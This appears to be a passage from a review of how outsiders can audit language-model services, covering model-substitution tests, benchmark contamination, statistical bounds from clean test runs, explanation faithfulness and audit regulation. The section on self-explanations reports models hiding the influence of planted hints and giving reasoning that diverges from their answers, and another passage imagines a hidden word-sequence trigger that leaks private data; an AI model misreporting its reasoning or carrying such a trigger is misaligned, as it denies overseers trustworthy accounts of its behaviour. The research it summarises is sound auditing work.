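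These tests compare a service with its own past, so they cannot show whether it was serving the advertised model at the start. To check this, Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, prompts models in four languages to name a random item, such as a number, colour or animal. Language models are bad at producing random answers, and the most common answers differ from model to model. For the typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71 per cent of the time. Bruckner compares how often a service gives each answer with the frequencies from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service.

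Over 165 models, at the threshold that made both kinds of error equally common, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors. The test is accurate enough for screening, but not for an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, it would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950. It also can't check the developer's own service, because that service supplies the reference.

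A dishonest provider might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, after adjusting for the provider's likely temperature setting. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was a previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The auditor has to run the advertised model to score the answers, so the method works only for open-weight models.

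All these methods can provide strong evidence that a model has changed, but none can prove that it has not. A provider could recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's remedy is to choose new everyday questions for each audit, which look like ordinary traffic.

### Test questions that leak into training

Even if the model stays the same, its test scores may be misleading because its training data may contain the test questions, often with their answers. This is called data contamination. Many benchmarks are online, and developers collect training text from the web. La Malfa and colleagues mention a 2023 paper that reported that GPT-4 could pass MIT exams. The paper was withdrawn after other researchers raised concerns, including possible contamination.

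Test questions can also enter the training data when people use a service, which La Malfa and colleagues call user contamination. A researcher may send new questions to a model, and the provider may then use them to train the next version. The first test is valid, but later tests with the same questions may not be. In 2023, OpenAI by default trained on prompts from its website but not on those sent through its API. Some other companies offered no way to opt out.

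Searching the training data for exact phrases from a test can find some leaks but can miss reworded questions. Publishing test data only in compressed form doesn't prevent leaks, because a model that can browse the web and run code might unpack it. Writing new questions for every test is expensive and may not be enough, since the same information can appear elsewhere. For example, there are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a new addition question may already appear in one of the many exercise sheets on the web.

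La Malfa and colleagues propose a registry of models and test data. Researchers could use it to check whether a model was trained on particular questions, without seeing the rest of its training data, and leave out of their tests any that it was. Developers could use it to remove test questions before training. The registry would work best for exact copies, because recognising a reworded question is much harder. It would also depend on developers' cooperation, without which La Malfa and colleagues see no complete solution.

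Contamination also affects claims about emergent abilities, which are skills that appear in large models without specific training. Showing that a model can solve a new kind of problem requires knowing that its training data contained nothing similar. Outsiders usually cannot check this for a model they can only query.

### What a clean test proves

La Malfa and colleagues admit that certificates of optimality and robustness, such as those from their 2021 work, do not scale beyond small models. They therefore favour approximate methods and probabilistic guarantees. The simplest probabilistic guarantee requires only queries to the model.

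Suppose a tester draws *n* prompts independently from a fixed distribution, sends each one to the model once and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 100 prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per cent, and if 3,000 produce none, it is about 0.1 per cent. With one failure among 3,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.16 per cent.

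The bound holds for models of any size, and it covers the randomness in the answers as well as the choice of prompts. But a failure rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high, because a service that answers a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be within the bound.

The calculation also depends on several conditions:

- **The system stays the same.** If the provider changes the model or its settings the next day, the bound no longer applies. It can cover a provider that randomly sends some requests to a cheaper model, as long as the proportions stay the same.
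- **Real prompts come from the same distribution.** Suppose the model always fails on one kind of question, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts. There is a 74 per cent chance that a test with 3,000 prompts finds no failure. If that kind makes up 5 per cent of real prompts, the actual failure rate is at least 5 per cent.
- **The prompts are independent.** Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions are 3,000 prompts, but they provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated questions.
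- **The tester reports every attempt.** If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a single test of 3,000 prompts comes out clean about 5 per cent of the time. In 20 such tests, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean result.

Someone also has to recognise failures correctly, which can be difficult for free-form answers.

Even when all the conditions hold, the bound does not cover the worst case. For example, a model might reveal private data whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of ten words. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 10^40 possible sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. The failure rate would be far below 0.1 per cent, yet anyone who knew the sequence could trigger the failure every time.

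Ruling out such a failure with queries would require trying every permitted prompt. This is possible if the list of prompts is short and the service is deterministic, but the result applies only to that list and that version of the system.

### Explanations that a model writes about itself

Users can also ask a model why it gave a particular answer. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the reply provides no basis for trust, because the model generates it like any other text, as a likely continuation of the conversation. The stated reason may have had no part in producing the answer. They contrast the model with a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests, such as whether a review contains "really good". If a decision tree misclassifies a review, a user can trace the mistake to a particular test.

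Three common criteria for judging an explanation are whether people can understand it immediately (explicitness), whether it identifies what actually determined the answer (faithfulness), and whether it changes little when the input changes slightly (stability). Language models are good at giving explicit explanations, but nothing ensures that those explanations are faithful or stable.

La Malfa and colleagues want explanations that imply the output, as optimal robust explanations do for small classifiers. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y*, an explanation *E* and a set of axioms *H*, they write this as

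*E*, *x* ⊨_*H* *y*

which means that, given the axioms, the explanation and the prompt together logically imply the answer. They do not specify the axioms, and the requirement depends heavily on them. If *H* fully describes a deterministic model, the prompt alone already implies the answer, so even an empty explanation would pass. If *H* contains only general knowledge, an explanation can be a valid argument for the answer without being the model's reason for giving it. The robust explanations of 2021 avoid the first problem because they fix only some of the words and let the others vary.

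With queries alone, one can test a weaker version of that idea as one would test an anchor, by randomly replacing the words outside the explanation. If the answer stays the same in 3,000 independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that it would stay the same for at least 99.9 per cent of replacements drawn in that way.

Queries can also show that an explanation is incomplete. The usual method is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint in its explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind, including one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

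Both are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), such models explain themselves more faithfully than others but are still far from reliable. Users can also be shown less than the full reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

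Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are somewhat artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", with reasoning to support each answer. It tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the model behaves as its explanation suggests. Interpretability tools, which use the model's internals, brought no improvement in experiments with Qwen3-8B, so the difficulty is not only that companies keep their weights secret.

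*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) comes close to what La Malfa and colleagues asked for. It calls written reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. Testing for necessity helps identify reasoning that only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. But the test requires altering the reasoning and letting the model continue from there, which a service may not allow. Some of the paper's measures also use gradients, which require access to the weights.

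### Version records and access for auditors

La Malfa and colleagues suggest that providers compute a hash of all of a model's parameters and publish a log of every update, so that researchers can state exactly which version they tested. But users can't compute the hash, so they would have to trust the provider to serve the version in the log. The hash also wouldn't reflect changes to filters or settings, and such a change may be what happened with the Claude model. Facchini recommends attaching a version record to every response.

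La Malfa and colleagues also want providers to keep old versions available for as long as possible and to announce changes in advance. They acknowledge that old versions keep known flaws, including jailbreak vulnerabilities that newer versions have fixed. Restricting old versions to approved researchers would reduce the risk, but fewer people could then audit them. Providers could also test every new version on benchmarks that researchers have registered. Without such help, outsiders have to keep repeating their own tests, which is expensive.

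For closer inspection, La Malfa and colleagues recommend giving auditors the source code, or at least a very detailed description of the model, on condition that they do not share it. They accept that companies have a reason not to publish everything, since a competitor with more computing power could take advantage of what they publish.

Some laws already rely on audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems and monitoring once they are in use. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, so a model can disappear while its audit is still legally valid. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini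 3.7 Flash, then less than two months old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini therefore argues that a change of model, rather than a fixed date, should trigger a new audit.

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by running an open-weight model itself. It can then keep the same version, make the output deterministic and give auditors full access. In 2023, this often meant using a much weaker model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of benchmark scores and finds that the gap is now a matter of months. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

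The gap can be wider for particular skills. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Companies may also have stronger unreleased models. Researchers can still use open-weight models to study something close to the current state of the art, but a result about Kimi K3.1 Pro does not carry over to a closed model with the same score.
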